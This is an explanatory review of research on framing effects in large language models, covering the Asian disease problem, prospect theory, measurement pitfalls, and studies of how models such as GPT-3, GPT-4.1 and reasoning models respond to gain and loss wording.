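# Framing effects in large language models' choices and judgments

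## How a framing test works

A framing effect is a change in choice or judgment caused by describing the same facts in different but equivalent words. For example, people respond differently to beef labelled "80% lean" and beef labelled "20% fat" (Kühberger, 2023, *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*). Psychologists have studied such effects in people since the early 1980s. Since 2022, researchers have put the same kinds of question to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and some models have shown the effect too. This matters because people now ask these systems which treatment to choose or whether a project deserves more money, and the wording of their questions may affect the answers.

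### The Asian disease problem

Most of this research builds on an experiment in Tversky and Kahneman (1981), *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*. University students in the United States and Canada imagined that the US was preparing for an unusual Asian disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programs to combat it. A group of 152 students read a gain frame, which described the outcomes as lives saved, and another 155 read a loss frame, which described them as deaths.

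| Frame | Sure option | Gamble |
|---|---|---|
| Gain | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance of saving all 600, 2/3 chance of saving nobody (28%) |
| Loss | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that all 600 die (78%) |

Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

The two programs have the same expected value, which is the sum of an option's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The sure option saves 1 × 200 = 200 lives, and the gamble saves (1/3 × 600) + (2/3 × 0) = 200 lives on average. Under the loss wording, the sure option means 400 deaths and the gamble means 2/3 × 600 = 400 deaths on average, so the expected number of survivors is still 200. A person can reasonably choose the sure option to avoid gambling with lives, or the gamble for a chance of saving everybody. But choosing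 one under the first wording and the other under the second is inconsistent, because the outcomes are identical. Decision theorists call the rule this breaks description invariance.

Each student saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. But if the two groups were alike, at least 50% of the students (72 minus 22) would have chosen the sure option in the gain frame and the gamble in the loss frame.

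Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal with prospect theory, which they had published in 1979. In this theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, and each further life or dollar counts for a little less than the one before. The word "saved" sets the reference point at everybody dead, so saving 200 lives feels more than a third as good as saving 600, and people choose the sure option. The word "die" sets it at everybody alive, so 600 deaths feel less than one and a half times as bad as 400, and people prefer the gamble to a certain loss. Kühberger gives the formula that Tversky and Kahneman fitted in 1992, in which the felt value of a gain of size *x* is *x* to the power 0.88. Leaving aside the theory's adjustment of probabilities, the gamble is then worth about 88% as much as the sure option in the gain frame and feels about 95% as bad in the loss frame.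 Losses also weigh roughly twice as much as gains in the theory, but that factor multiplies both options in the loss frame and cancels out.

### Three effects that share a name

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, which presents a choice between a sure option and a gamble in terms of either gains or losses. Studies of language models often also use "framing" to mean two other things.

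In attribute framing, people judge a single thing after one of its properties is described in a positive or a negative light. Claus and Walch (2024), in *Numeral Modification and Framing Effects*, used an example from the 1980s in which a manager decides whether to give a project team more money. The manager reads either that 30 of the team's last 50 projects were successful or that 20 of the last 50 were unsuccessful. In their experiment, 92.3% approved the request after the first description and 65.4% after the second. Prospect theory is a theory of risk, so it explains little here, where there is no gamble. The usual explanation is that a positive label calls up positive associations.

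The reflection effect is a reversal of risk preference when real losses replace real gains of the same size. In an example from Fisher's *Rationalising Framing Effects* (2020), people choose between a sure gain of $200 and a 50% chance of gaining $400, then between a sure loss of $200 and a 50% chance of losing $400. Prospect theory predicts that they will take the sure gain but gamble to avoid the sure loss. Tversky and Kahneman found this pattern with different amounts and probabilities: 84% preferred a sure gain of $240 to a 25% chance of gaining $1,000, and 87% preferred a 75% chance of losing $1,000 to a sure loss of $750. This may be a puzzle for expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, but it does not violate description invariance, because gaining $200 and losing $200 are different outcomes and a person may treat them differently without being influenced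 by the wording.

A framing test can change the situation as well as the wording. In *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, Payne (2025) tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended thinking). In one scenario, a coach must choose tactics with two minutes left in a championship game. The game is tied in what Payne calls the gain frame, and the team is 15 points behind in the loss frame. Payne gave every option the same expected value, half a point, but a coach who is 15 points down has an ordinary sporting reason to try something desperate, unlike a coach in a tied game. Switching tactics between the two versions is therefore evidence about a model's attitude to risk when behind, but only weak evidence that the model is sensitive to wording.

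### Moving the test to a language model

A single model can't supply a pool of participants with different backgrounds, so researchers adapt the experiment by putting each version of a question in a fresh conversation. Each conversation stands in for a new participant who has read only one version. If both versions were in the same conversation, the model could compare them and match its second answer to its first, much as people typically recognize that the two frames are equivalent when they see them together.

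The researcher then repeats each prompt many times. A model generates its answer by randomly drawing each word or word fragment from a list of candidates with different probabilities, so the same prompt can lead to the sure option on one run and the gamble on the next. The researcher uses the share of runs that end in the sure option in place of the share of people who chose it. The two are only loosely comparable, because the runs all come from one model, whereas people differ from one another. More runs give a more precise estimate of how the model answers that prompt, but they do not show whether a slightly different prompt would give the same result.

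Temperature controls how often the model picks a word other than the most likely one, and it can badly distort a framing test. At temperature zero, the model nearly always picks the most likely word. Suppose the model has a 51% probability of choosing the sure option in the gain frame and 49% in the loss frame. At temperature zero, that small difference becomes 100% against 0%. A large drop, from 95% to 55%, disappears because the sure option is still the more likely answer in both frames. Results at different temperatures are therefore hard to compare, and a study that does not report its temperature is hard to interpret.

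The order of the options can also affect the results. In a study of people, *Risky-choice framing effects persist when option descriptions are matched and complete*, DeKay (2026) randomized which program came first and was labeled "Program A", because listing the sure option first can enlarge the framing effect. With models, the main concern is a tendency to choose whichever option comes first or is labeled A. If that is always the sure option, a model with this tendency will appear to prefer certainty. If the tendency is strong enough, the model will pick the sure option in nearly every run of both frames, hiding any effect of the wording.

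The problem's text, results and explanation appear in many books and web pages of the kind that models train on, so a model may reproduce a textbook answer. Payne wrote new scenarios for this reason, with three options instead of two. In the main experiment, he ran each condition 25 times per model, asked for the decision and its rationale in a single prompt, and excluded the 2.3% of replies that his software could not read cleanly.

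### Measuring the effect

The framing gap is the share choosing the sure option under the gain frame minus the share under the loss frame, in percentage points. For the 1981 students it is 72 − 22 = 50 points. Zero means no effect, and a negative number means the sure option was more popular under the loss frame.

The 50-point gap from 1981 is large even for people. Kühberger reports a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies of similar problems in which 63% chose the sure gain and 41% the sure loss, a gap of 22 points. In a later project that varied the topic, amounts, probabilities and layout, the gap averaged about 26 points. A model with a gap of 25 points is therefore about as susceptible to framing as people usually are, though it would look unusually steady if compared only with the 1981 figure.

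A gap can exist even when the majority makes the same choice in both frames. Kühberger imagines an experiment in which 10 of 30 people choose the sure gain and 3 of 30 choose the sure loss. Most people gamble in both groups, but the gap is 23 points. A sizable gap can also arise by chance. If a model is evenly split between two options in both frames and is run 25 times per frame, the gap will fall within about 28 points of zero in 95% of experiments, a range that extends beyond the typical human effect.

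Some researchers instead count how often a model's answer changes between frames. That count means little without same-frame disagreement, which is how often the answers differ when the identical prompt is repeated. A model that behaved like the 1981 students would choose the sure option in 72% of gain-frame runs and 22% of loss-frame runs. If one run from each frame were paired at random, the answers would differ 62% of the time (0.72 × 0.78 + 0.28 × 0.22). But two gain-frame runs would differ 40% of the time (2 × 0.72 × 0.28), and two loss-frame runs 34% of the time. On average, then, 37 of the 62 percentage points would appear even without a change of frame.

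The remaining 25 points are the square of the framing gap (0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25). This relationship holds for any pair of percentages as long as the runs are independent, so a gap of 10 points adds only one point of disagreement to the baseline. A model that picks at random will give different answers under the two frames half the time, even though its framing gap is zero.

### Do the two frames mean the same thing?

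The test assumes that the two wordings are equivalent. David Mandel, a psychologist at Defence Research and Development Canada and York University, thinks that for most readers they are not, because in ordinary speech a number often means "at least" that number. Read this way, "200 people will be saved" allows for all 600 to live, while "400 people will die" means that no more than 200 can. The sure option is then better in the gain frame, and someone who takes it there but gambles in the loss frame has made two sensible choices.

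*Communicating numeric quantities in context* (Mandel, 2015) supports this with an experiment about 600 people at risk in a war-torn region. After choosing, participants said how they had understood the number in the sure option. Of these participants, 64% had read it as "at least", 30% as "exactly" and 6% as "at most", and the framing effect appeared only among those who had read it as "at least". Mandel also noticed that the original wording of the gamble accounted for all 600 people, while the sure option omitted the outcome for 400 of them in one frame and 200 in the other. When he added the missing outcome ("200 people will be saved and 400 people will not be saved"), "at least" readings fell to 24% and the framing effect disappeared.

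Others tried adding the word "exactly", and their results mostly went against Mandel. Simmons and Nelson (2013) point out in *Exactly* that the word reduced the gap in Mandel's data from 32 points to 16, and that this reduction was not statistically significant with about 38 people per group. They repeated the procedure with about 98 people per group and found a strong framing effect despite "exactly". Their colleague Uri Simonsohn had been using the word in a yearly classroom demonstration, where 63% of students chose the sure option in the gain frame and 25% in the loss frame. Claus and Walch found a smaller gap of 17 points with the German equivalent, *genau*, among 52 students who saw both frames with other tasks in between.

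Claus and Walch also doubt the 64%. Mandel asked about the number immediately after the choice, so people may have reported whichever reading justified what they had just done. In an earlier experiment, when Claus put unrelated tasks between the two questions, 79% said they had read the number as exact, and they also showed a framing effect.

The missing half of the sure option has more support as an explanation. In DeKay's experiment with 1,697 US adults, the standard wording produced a gap of 23.7 points, and complete descriptions of both options cut it to about 10. Earlier studies had typically found no effect with complete descriptions, but most were small. So more than half of the usual gap seems to depend on what the options leave out, though not necessarily because people read the stated number as "at least" that many. They may respond to whether an option mentions good news, bad news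 or both. For the remaining 10 points, DeKay suggests that "400 people will not be saved" sounds less grim than "no people will be saved", which would make the sure option more appealing in the gain frame.

Fisher argues that even if people read "200" as "at least 200", their choices are rational only if the sentence really means that in context. Whether it does is a philosophical question that more data of this kind will not settle. A speaker's choice of frame may also hint at what worries the speaker, which is another way two arithmetically equal descriptions can carry different information.

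Language models learn from human writing and could pick up the same habits of reading, so the same dispute applies to them. If a test uses the word "exactly" and states both halves of every option, a gap is much less likely to come from the model reading the two versions as different outcomes. The results also need to be compared with those of people who saw fully described options. A model with a 10-point gap on such options is about as susceptible as DeKay's participants, although that gap is small compared with the 22 to 26 points that people show on the usual wording.

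## Choices between a sure option and a gamble

### Early tests on GPT-3

*Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases* (Jones and Steinhardt, 2022) reports one of the earliest framing tests on a language model. It gave the disease problem to GPT-3, an OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. The sure option read "Exactly 200 people will be saved" or "Exactly 400 people will die", so each wording gave an exact number but left out the other half of the outcome.

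They also varied the population, using eight values from 60 to 6,000, and the fraction saved for certain, using eleven values from 1/6 to 5/6. This fraction was also the gamble's chance of saving everybody. For each combination, they swapped which option came first and which was called A, making 704 prompts across the two frames.

| Chance that the gamble saves everybody | Gamble chosen under "saved" | Gamble chosen under "die" | Framing gap (points) |
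|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1/2 | 11.3% | 60.0% | 48.7 |
| Exactly 1/2 | 21.9% | 46.9% | 25.0 |
| Above 1/2 | 84.4% | 93.8% | 9.4 |
| All prompts | 45.4% | 74.1% | 28.7 |

When the gamble's chance of success was below one half, the gap between frames was close to the 50 percentage points found among students in 1981, whose gamble had a 1/3 chance of success. But with the "saved" wording, GPT-3's choices depended even more on the probability than on the frame. It took the gamble in 11.3% of prompts when failure was more likely and in 84.4% when success was more likely, although the two options always had the same expected value. At these better odds, it gambled so often in both frames that the wording could make little difference. Jones and Steinhardt suspect that people might do the same, but they did not test people. A gap measured on the standard problem may therefore be a poor predictor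 of choices with better odds.

Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, tried 12 classic scenarios that did not include the disease problem. They also found a framing effect, in a pair of money gambles that Kahneman and Tversky had used with people. In the gain version, a player has just received $1,000 and chooses between a guaranteed $500 more and a 50% chance of $1,000 more. In the loss version, the player has received $2,000 and chooses between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. In both versions, the sure option leaves the player with $1,500, and the gamble leaves $1,000 or $2,000 with equal probability.

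In the appendix to their 2022 preprint, Binz and Schulz give GPT-3's probability of choosing the gamble as 0.5151 in the gain version and 0.6165 in the loss version, a gap of about 10 percentage points. They expressed the difference as a log-odds ratio. The odds of gambling were 0.6165/0.3835 = 1.608 in the loss version and 0.5151/0.4849 = 1.062 in the gain version, so the log-odds ratio is ln(1.608/1.062) = 0.41. A positive value means a shift in the same direction as people's. This is a modest effect from a single pair of questions. The two versions are also equivalent only if the player counts the initial payment as part of the outcome, because someone who regards the $2,000 as already theirs faces a real loss.

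GPT-3 showed three of the six human biases that the money gambles tested for. It was subject to the framing effect, preferred guaranteed outcomes even when their expected value was slightly lower, and gave too much weight to differences between small probabilities. It did not show the reflection effect.

Binz and Schulz distrusted their results on the 12 classic scenarios because GPT-3's training data probably included those scenarios or similar ones. Small changes to the prompts also caused errors. In one logic puzzle, GPT-3 correctly chose cards A and 7 when the prompt listed the cards in the order A, K, 4, 7, but it chose A and K when the order was 4, 7, A, K.

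Tests of chatbots followed in 2023. Suri, Slater and colleagues (2023), in *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?*, reported attribute framing in GPT-3.5's ratings of a medicine, rather than a framing effect in choices between a sure option and a gamble. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, used a disease problem, and ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard all chose different programs in the two frames. When Talboy and Fuller retested Bard in August 2023, it chose consistently. Without repeated runs, a single switch or consistent pair of answers is weak evidence for or against a framing effect.

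### Six models that answer directly

In November 2026, Chandramouli and Gernand reported a much larger experiment in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, with 11,519 choices from six models released in 2024 and 2025. They turned off the reasoning step of Gemini 2.5 Flash so that all six would answer directly.

Each of their four scenarios put 600 units at risk: people in an outbreak, thousands of dollars in a reserve fund, pieces of city equipment in a storm, or hectares of forest in a wildfire. The sure option saved a third of them, and the gamble saved all or none. The gamble had a 1-in-3 chance of success for the outbreak and the storm, but the prompt gave only a range of 10% to 50% for the fund and the wildfire. In those two scenarios, the sure option and the gamble did not necessarily have equal expected values, but each option's expected value was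 the same in both frames.

The original scenarios framed the outbreak and the fund in terms of gains, and the storm and the wildfire in terms of losses. A difference between frames could therefore have come from the topics, so Chandramouli and Gernand wrote a mirrored version of each scenario in the opposite frame. They ran every version 30 times in new conversations, at temperature 1.0, with the options in random order. The table combines the results for the original and mirrored scenarios. Its last three columns come from runs in which the models could first read two, three or four cards of extra information.

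| Model | Sure option, gain frame | Sure option, loss frame | Gap, no cards | Gap, 2 cards | Gap, 3 cards | Gap, 4 cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 100% | 38% | 62 | 11 | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 59% | 41 | 15 | 9 | 6 |
| Qwen3 235B | 98% | 28% | 69 | 2 | 7 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 70% | 27 | 17 | 9 | 7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 84% | 5% | 79 | 44 | 28 | 32 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 83% | 23% | 60 | 36 | 59 | 66 |

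Without cards, Gemini 2.5 Flash had a gap of 27 points, about the size people typically show on problems worded like this. The other five models had gaps of 41 to 79 points. Almost all the differences between models arose in the loss frame, because every model usually took the sure option in the gain frame.

The gap also depended on the exact wording. Chandramouli and Gernand tested two paraphrases of each original scenario, with the same numbers and the same frame. Across the original wording and the paraphrases, the gap without cards varied by 7 points for the most consistent model and by 50 for the least consistent. With 60 runs per frame for each version, chance could explain a few points of variation but not 50. A gap measured with one wording of one problem is therefore a rough estimate of how susceptible a model is to framing.

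### Reading more before choosing

The cards tested whether the wording of options affects a model's choice less when the model has more information about those options. Each of the seven cards covered a topic such as cost, timing, reliability or the worst case, with a line about each option. The model saw the cards' names, chose which to open, read those and then answered.

All six gaps were smaller with two cards than with none, but few became negligible. Under the threshold Chandramouli and Gernand had set, a gap was negligible only if its whole 95% confidence interval lay within 10 points of zero. Of the 18 combinations of model and card limit, only GPT-4.1 with four cards and Qwen3 with two met this threshold. Ten had a clear gap of at least 10 points, and six were inconclusive. With the paraphrases included, six of the 18 met the threshold, but that calculation gives the original scenarios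 three times the weight of the mirrored ones. More cards did not always reduce the gap. GPT-4o-mini's rose from 36 points with two cards to 66 with four, which was higher than with none.

Even where the gap shrank, the models may not have become less sensitive to wording, because most of the added details counted against the gamble. In the outbreak scenario, for example, the sure program took effect immediately and had mild side effects, while the gamble took about two weeks to work and had unknown side effects if extended to all 600 people. Such details could move a model that leaned toward the gamble in the loss frame toward the sure option. In the gain frame, it already chose the sure option nearly every time, so a general shift toward that option would close the gap by itself.

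A model that opened both the "Benefits" and "Worst case" cards had also in effect seen both frames, since the first described what each option would save and the second what it would lose. Adding cards also changed the prompt format from one turn to two, because the model first chose what to read and then answered. This format change could explain part of the drop between zero and two cards, but not the changes between two and four, where the format stayed the same. Separating these explanations would require cards balanced between the two options.

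Chandramouli and Gernand also gave the original scenarios and the cards to 198 students at Penn State. When the students had opened at most one card, they chose the sure option 69% of the time in the gain scenarios and 49% in the loss scenarios. When they had opened more, there was no clear difference between the two frames. But the students decided how many cards to open, always saw the gain scenarios first and never saw a topic in both frames. The drop in the framing effect could therefore reflect fatigue, the topics or the kind of student who opens more cards, so it is not good evidence that information reduces framing effects in people.

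### Do models recognize the textbook problem?

Most of the gap that remained in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o came from the outbreak scenario, the only one of the four based on a famous original. When the prompt said that "400 people will die for certain" and cards were available, GPT-4.1 took the sure option in 66 of 90 runs and GPT-4o in 59 of 90. In every other scenario, both models took it at least 96% of the time. Without the outbreak scenario, the gap with cards was at most 1 point for GPT-4.1 and at most 3 for GPT-4o.

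The two models may have been following a pattern learned from the published problem, or they may have been responding to the mention of deaths, which appeared only in the outbreak scenario. Chandramouli and Gernand did not test which of the two mattered. The outbreak also did not stand out in every model. With cards, GPT-4o-mini took the sure option in the loss frame less often for the reserve fund (19 of 90 runs) than for the outbreak (40 of 90), and Llama 4 Maverick took it equally often for the storm and the outbreak.

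Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested whether recognizing a psychological experiment affects the choices of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI. Some prompts named the experiment, and others presented the same choice as a routine task. In half of the runs, Bose replaced the disease outbreak with an invented logistics failure. In the routine version, the model nearly always took the sure option, and the gap between framings was about 2 points in both scenarios. When the prompt named the experiment, the gap rose to 62 points for the disease outbreak and 79 for the logistics failure.

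If the model had been recalling the published percentages, the gap should have been larger for the disease problem. Bose concludes that the model was not recalling them, but may have learned what a framing experiment is supposed to show and acted accordingly. This explanation fits another result, in which the effect reversed to −32 points for the disease and −46 for the logistics failure when the prompt also described the model as skeptical and comfortable disagreeing with others. However, Bose used only one model and one scenario of each kind.

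A hint in the prompt could also have enlarged the gaps that Chandramouli and Gernand found. Their prompts began by telling the model that it was "a participant in a decision-making study", which is a much weaker hint than naming the experiment. Comparing the two studies cannot show whether the hint had an effect, because they used different models and gpt-oss-120B reasons before it answers.

*Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues, 2026) tests Jev, a model made by the company TypeSafe. Instead of writing text, Jev assigns a probability to each option and chooses the one with the highest. On the original framing problem, it chose the sure option in 100% of gain-frame responses and 97% of loss-frame responses. Yet the loss frame raised the probability it assigned to the gamble by 34 percentage points on average. As with a model at temperature zero, this large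 shift rarely changed the choice because the sure option usually remained more likely.

After Imperatrice and colleagues edited the scenario, Jev chose the sure option every time, and the loss frame lowered the probability Jev assigned to the gamble by about 11 points instead of raising it. Such shifts can matter even when the choice stays the same, because software may act on the probability. For instance, a company might let a program handle a request automatically only when the model's probability is at least 80%.

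The reversal does not establish that Jev had memorized the original, because it rests on one famous scenario and one edited one, and Jev's answers can evidently change from one unfamiliar version of a problem to another. Another test in the same study asked whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and also belong to an activist group. Jev answered correctly in all 500 responses to a well-known version and wrongly in all 500 responses to an edited one, which by itself might suggest memorization. But when Imperatrice and colleagues wrote 30 more versions, Jev was always right on 11 of them and always wrong on nine.

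### How much depends on the scenario

In Payne's new scenarios, the effect varied greatly with the subject. The table shows how often the models chose the risk-free option out of the three, with results pooled across GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 (with and without extended thinking).

| Scenario | Risk-free option, gain frame | Risk-free option, loss frame | Framing gap (points) |
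|---|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 88.8% | 8.0% | 81 |
| Border dispute | 67.5% | 25.2% | 42 |
| Maritime crisis | 54.6% | 24.2% | 30 |
| Border dispute, in French | 40.0% | 24.8% | 15 |
| Business merger | 62.4% | 65.6% | −3 |
| Trade route | 82.1% | 88.0% | −6 |
| Career change | 41.6% | 87.2% | −46 |

Payne argues that this pattern rules out simple memorization. If the models had only learned from the psychology literature that people gamble when they are losing, they should have taken more risks in the loss version of every scenario, but all five took fewer in the loss version of the career change. He thinks the models instead picked up habits of judgment from how people write about each subject, such as boldness in sport and caution in business.

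The first half of this argument is stronger than the second, because the models clearly did not apply one rule everywhere. But Payne's loss frames often changed the facts as well as the wording, as in the championship game. The loss version of the career scenario also describes a declining industry with widespread layoffs, which is an ordinary reason to accept a guaranteed job. The table therefore shows that models respond to the situation, but not how much of the response is due to wording.

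The French version is more informative on that point because it described the same border dispute as the English one, so the stakes should have been the same even if the translation changed the tone. In the gain frame, the models chose to negotiate 67.5% of the time in English and 40.0% in French. They also chose the riskiest option, a full military operation, in 12 of the French runs and none of the English ones. Payne takes this as evidence that the bias depends on the particular words.

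Calculating expected values did not prevent framing effects. Payne had two models check the explanations given with each choice for such calculations. They found them in about 80% of the career decisions, where the frame had a large effect, and about 70% of the merger decisions, where it had almost none.

The effect disappeared when Payne tested GPT-4o and o3 with mathematical notation instead of stories. Both models judged the options equally good in nearly every run of both frames, and they always took the risk-free option when he made them pick one. He concludes that the bias lies in the language of the scenarios. However, in the answers he quotes from o3, the model assumes that an outcome's value is proportional to its size. On that assumption, options with equal expected value are equally good, and the model only has to do the arithmetic. The test shows that both models could calculate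 correctly in either frame, but it gave them little opportunity to express a preference about risk.

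## Whether reasoning and training remove the effect

Most of the large gaps described so far came from models that answered directly. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, could write out both halves of each outcome, find that the two frames match, and give the same answer in both. Two studies from 2026 looked for this improvement, and their results seem at first to conflict.

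### Reasoning models and simple gambles

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, compared 20 models with 360 people in the United States. The models were seven widely used ones, seven open ones and six partly trained versions of Olmo 3, an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI. People and models made the same three choices, each between two options, with the amounts presented as winnings in one version and as losses in the other.

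| Option A | Option B | Expected value, A and B | Better if winning | Better if losing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 and 32.64 | A | B |
| 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 and 3,500 | A | B |
| 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 and 0.80 | B | A |

The widely used models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all reasoning models, chose much like an imaginary agent that always takes the option with the higher expected value, with correlations from 0.86 to 1. The other group was what Ge and colleagues call conversational models, meaning models trained mainly to answer directly. These were GPT-4.1, DeepSeek Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, and their correlations were below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart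 from expected value.

Switching between gains and losses or changing the order of the options barely affected the reasoning models' consistency. Both changes strongly influenced the conversational models, which also appeared more sensitive to gains and losses than people were.

### What the consistency score rewards

The loss version of these gambles replaces real gains with real losses, so it is closer to a test of the reflection effect than to the disease problem.

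The scoring formula confirms this. Ge and colleagues define frame consistency as 1 minus the average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|, where p is the share of answers that pick a given option. A perfect score requires the preference to reverse when gains become losses. Applied to the second pair in the table, the formula gives these scores to four imaginary ways of choosing:

| Way of choosing | Gambles to win | Gambles to avoid losing | Score |
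|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes the higher expected value | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Takes the sure gain, gambles to avoid the sure loss | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Always takes the sure option | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The second row shows the reflection effect, and it receives the maximum score. A chooser who always takes the sure option scores zero, although that is a consistent attitude to risk.

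The last row casts doubt on the comparison with people. Ge and colleagues treated the 360 participants as a single pool, which was much less decisive than the models. Answers that split close to evenly score well on this formula whatever the reason for the split, so people may have looked resistant to framing partly because they disagreed with one another. The conversational models may have had the opposite problem, because they were strongly influenced by order, and a model that always picks the first option listed would score zero if the formula compares gains and losses within each order. Both points are inferences from the formula that Ge and colleagues do not make.

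The experiment shows that the leading reasoning models usually choose the option with the higher expected value, for both gains and losses. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly kept doing so when the question listed 20 or 100 past payoffs instead of stating the odds. The smaller open reasoning models' choices were much further from maximizing expected value.

### Longer thinking on judgment calls

*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (Kraishan, 2026) used 30 short management scenarios without a calculable answer, five for each of six biases. The model answered a control version of each scenario and a version with an irrelevant change, such as a different frame, on a 7- or 11-point scale. The score is the shift between the two average answers as a fraction of the scale. It is positive if the answers shifted in the direction people's usually do and negative if they shifted the other way.

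Kraishan paired each reasoning model with a counterpart that answered directly. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1, the counterpart was the same model with thinking switched off. For DeepSeek-R1 it was DeepSeek-V3, and for the thinking version of Qwen3 it was the non-thinking version. Kraishan also ran the reasoning models with thinking limits of 1,024, 4,096 and 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words).

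Across all six biases, the reasoning models were no less biased. Their shifts were larger by 0.031 of the scale on average (95% confidence interval −0.010 to 0.074). The typical shift was roughly a quarter of the scale, so this result is consistent with reasoning reducing bias slightly, but not by a large amount.

The limits had little effect on how long most of the models reasoned. GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at every setting above zero, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest limit. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 reasoned longer as its limit rose, from an average of 437 tokens to 620, and its biases did not shrink. The study therefore tested fairly brief reasoning, and much longer reasoning might have a different effect.

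The average framing score was −0.336, meaning that changing the frame moved answers by about a third of the scale in the opposite direction from people's. All seven models shifted this way, and the shift did not reliably shrink as they used more thinking tokens. Among the other biases, only anchoring, the pull of an irrelevant number on an estimate, went in the same direction as in people, with a score of 0.163. Loss aversion, escalation of commitment and confirmation bias went in the opposite direction in every model, but not reliably across scenarios, and the availability effect was close to zero.

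Kraishan argues that chance in the choice of scenarios would not produce an effect in the same direction in seven models. But all seven answered the same five framing scenarios, so a quirk in the scenarios' wording or scoring could push every model the same way. There would then be little reason to expect more thinking to remove the shift. The reversal also contrasts with Chandramouli and Gernand's results, in which all six models moved in the human direction when choosing between a sure option and a gamble. The reversal needs confirmation on many more scenarios.

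Kraishan cites an earlier result that seems to favor reasoning. In a 2025 study by Knipper and colleagues, the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 resisted framing better than other models, though they did no better on other biases. Kraishan points out that the two findings are compatible, because a test that counts only shifts in the human direction will record a model that shifts the other way as resistant.

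### Do the two studies conflict?

Both studies tested GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so a difference in models is unlikely to be the main explanation. The tasks differ much more. In each of Ge and colleagues' pairs, one option has the higher expected value, so a model that calculates correctly and follows the result will answer consistently. In the disease problem, both options have an expected value of 200 lives saved, so the calculation can't decide the choice, but the wording can. Kraishan's scenarios leave even more room for framing effects because they require a judgment that calculation can't settle.

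On this reading, reasoning protects a model from framing when a calculation can settle the question, and may have little effect otherwise. This is an inference from two studies that differ in many ways, including what they count as framing. It fits Payne's career scenario, where calculating expected values did not prevent a large framing effect. It also fits the large gap Bose found in a reasoning model on the disease problem, although that gap nearly vanished when the prompt did not name the experiment.

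A direct test would give a model two kinds of disease problem, both with its thinking switched on and with it off. Both options would save 200 lives on average in the first kind, while the gamble would save 250 on average in the second. If the inference is right, thinking should shrink the framing gap much more in the second kind. The test would also need to use current models, since both studies used models from 2025 or earlier.

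### Asking a model to explain itself

Users can also ask an ordinary model to reason step by step before it answers, a technique called chain-of-thought prompting. In *More or Less Wrong*, Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi (2025) tested it on 300 arithmetic problems. Each problem describes two people's spending, time or other quantities, and the model must decide whether the second person's total is more than, less than or equal to the first's. The prompts also contained "more", "less" or "equal" as a cue, either in a question or in a remark about one of the people.

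The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 3.7, Claude Haiku 3.5 and two small versions of Qwen2.5. When they had to answer in one word, their mistakes tended to match the cue. For instance, with the cue "equal", one model answered "equal" in 94% of the cases where that was wrong. Free-form reasoning brought most of these error rates below 30%, but the cues still had some influence.

Reasoning helped less when the model had to put its answer in a fixed data format. The model often calculated correctly but then used the cue word in its conclusion. For example, if the second person had spent more and the cue was "less", the model might conclude that the first person spent less, which is true but puts the wrong label in the answer field.

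Asking models to explain their choices between gambles had mixed effects. Ge and colleagues found that asking for one sentence brought most models closer to the agent that maximizes expected value, while asking for a mathematical explanation often brought them less close. Both requests moved Claude Haiku 4.5 further away. The researchers did not control whether the explanation came before or after the choice, and because a model writes its answer from left to right, an explanation that follows the choice cannot change it.

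*Framing Matters* (Hwang, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested chain-of-thought prompting on dilemmas with no calculable answer, drawn from moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B all changed their decisions between differently framed versions more often when they reasoned first. The researchers note that such prompts also changed the answers to the original scenarios, so part of the increase may be general instability. The contrast with arithmetic still fits the idea that reasoning helps mainly when it can arrive at a correct answer, but the models were small and the study did not use gain and loss frames.

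### Which training makes the difference

Ge and colleagues compared pairs of open models that share an origin, with one pair each from Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-30B and Olmo-3-7B. In each pair, the version trained for mathematical reasoning made choices much closer to those of an agent that maximizes expected value. Larger models also tended to choose more like this agent than smaller ones did.

After its initial training on text, Olmo 3 learns to imitate example answers, then learns from comparisons of better and worse answers, and finally goes through reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers. Tests of partly trained versions showed no systematic effect of the last two stages on the model's choices between gambles. Ge and colleagues suggest that the reasoning and conversational versions diverge in the imitation stage, when they learn from different kinds of answer. The conversational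 version of Olmo-3-7B started from the reasoning version as it stood after that stage, so later training on direct answers may have weakened an existing habit of calculating.

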